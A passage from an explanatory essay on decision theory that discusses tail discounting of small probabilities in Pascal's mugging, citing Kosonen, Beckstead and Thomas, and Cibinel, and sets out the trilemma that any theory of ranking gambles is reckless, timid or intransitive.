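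Using small probabilities to break ties solves the problem with the free ticket, but Kosonen shows that it isn't enough. Suppose you ignore outcomes with less than a 3% chance. One gamble has a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100. The second is the same, except that it pays $100 instead of $10 in one case that has a 1% chance. The second gamble is never worse and sometimes better. But you ignore the $100 in both, and after scaling up the remaining probabilities, the first gamble is worth about $5.05 and the second only $5.

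Beckstead and Thomas describe a more defensible version called tail discounting. You rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore those at each end, except to break ties. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, you ignore the worst outcomes up to a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and the best outcomes up to the same total.

Tail discounting can make you take the mugger more seriously when you plan at home, before seeing e. Suppose you already think there is a one-in-a-million chance that humanity will soon be wiped out, and the mugger threatens something even worse. As in the earlier table, there is a 10⁻¹⁵ chance that you will see e and that his threat is genuine. Extinction already filled the worst 10⁻¹⁰ of the probability, which you ignore. Because his threat is worse, adding it to the ignored part moves a 10⁻¹⁵ probability of extinction into the part you count. You therefore treat his threat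 as if it were extinction, however many lives he names. If extinction is more than ten million times as bad as paying, you should plan to pay, and you would also pay after seeing e.

So your prior for ordinary disasters limits how much the mugger's threat can count. If no other disaster filled the tail, you would ignore his threat at home and count it later, as before. Kosonen shows that tail discounters also violate Independence.

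Tail discounting is also very sensitive near the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. If you apply the threshold to your posterior, even the weakest evidence can change your response completely by moving the probability across it, while evidence that multiplied the probability by a million would change nothing if the result were still below it. Pascal could easily misjudge such probabilities by a factor of a thousand, so he would rarely know which side of the threshold he was on.

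In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that no precise procedure for discounting small probabilities will work, because any such procedure, including tail discounting, will either recommend some long shots as extreme as those it was meant to rule out or produce cyclic preferences. If it recommends the long shots, a mugger can exploit you whether you use your prior or your posterior. If your preferences are cyclic, there may be no best plan on the prior, because for every plan there is another that you prefer.

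### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result and illustrate it with a story. You are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives you 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. You make 50,000 exchanges and die that night, because your final ticket had less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving you its 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

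They show that every theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless. For any sure reward and any probability above zero, there is some finite reward so large that you should give up the sure one for that chance of getting it.
- It is timid. At some point, no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
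- It is intransitive. You can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

The proof has the same steps as the story. If a theory isn't timid, a big enough increase in the reward always makes up for a slight fall in the probability. Repeating such exchanges can bring the probability as close to zero as you like. If preferences are transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless. The same argument works for threats, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

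No evidence arrives in the story, and its probabilities could be priors or posteriors. A mugger can persuade a reckless person by naming a large enough number, whichever they use. Beckstead and Thomas add that, on weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any certain finite reward. As in Pascal's Wager, evidence then makes no difference unless it reduces the probability of the infinite reward to zero.

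Bounded utility and discounting are both timid, but they affect planning differently. With bounded utility, you still maximise expected utility, so your plans agree with your later choices under the usual assumptions, and the prior affects both in the same way. With discounting, you have to decide which probability to compare with the threshold, and Kosonen argues that none of the standard ways of avoiding the resulting money pump is satisfactory.
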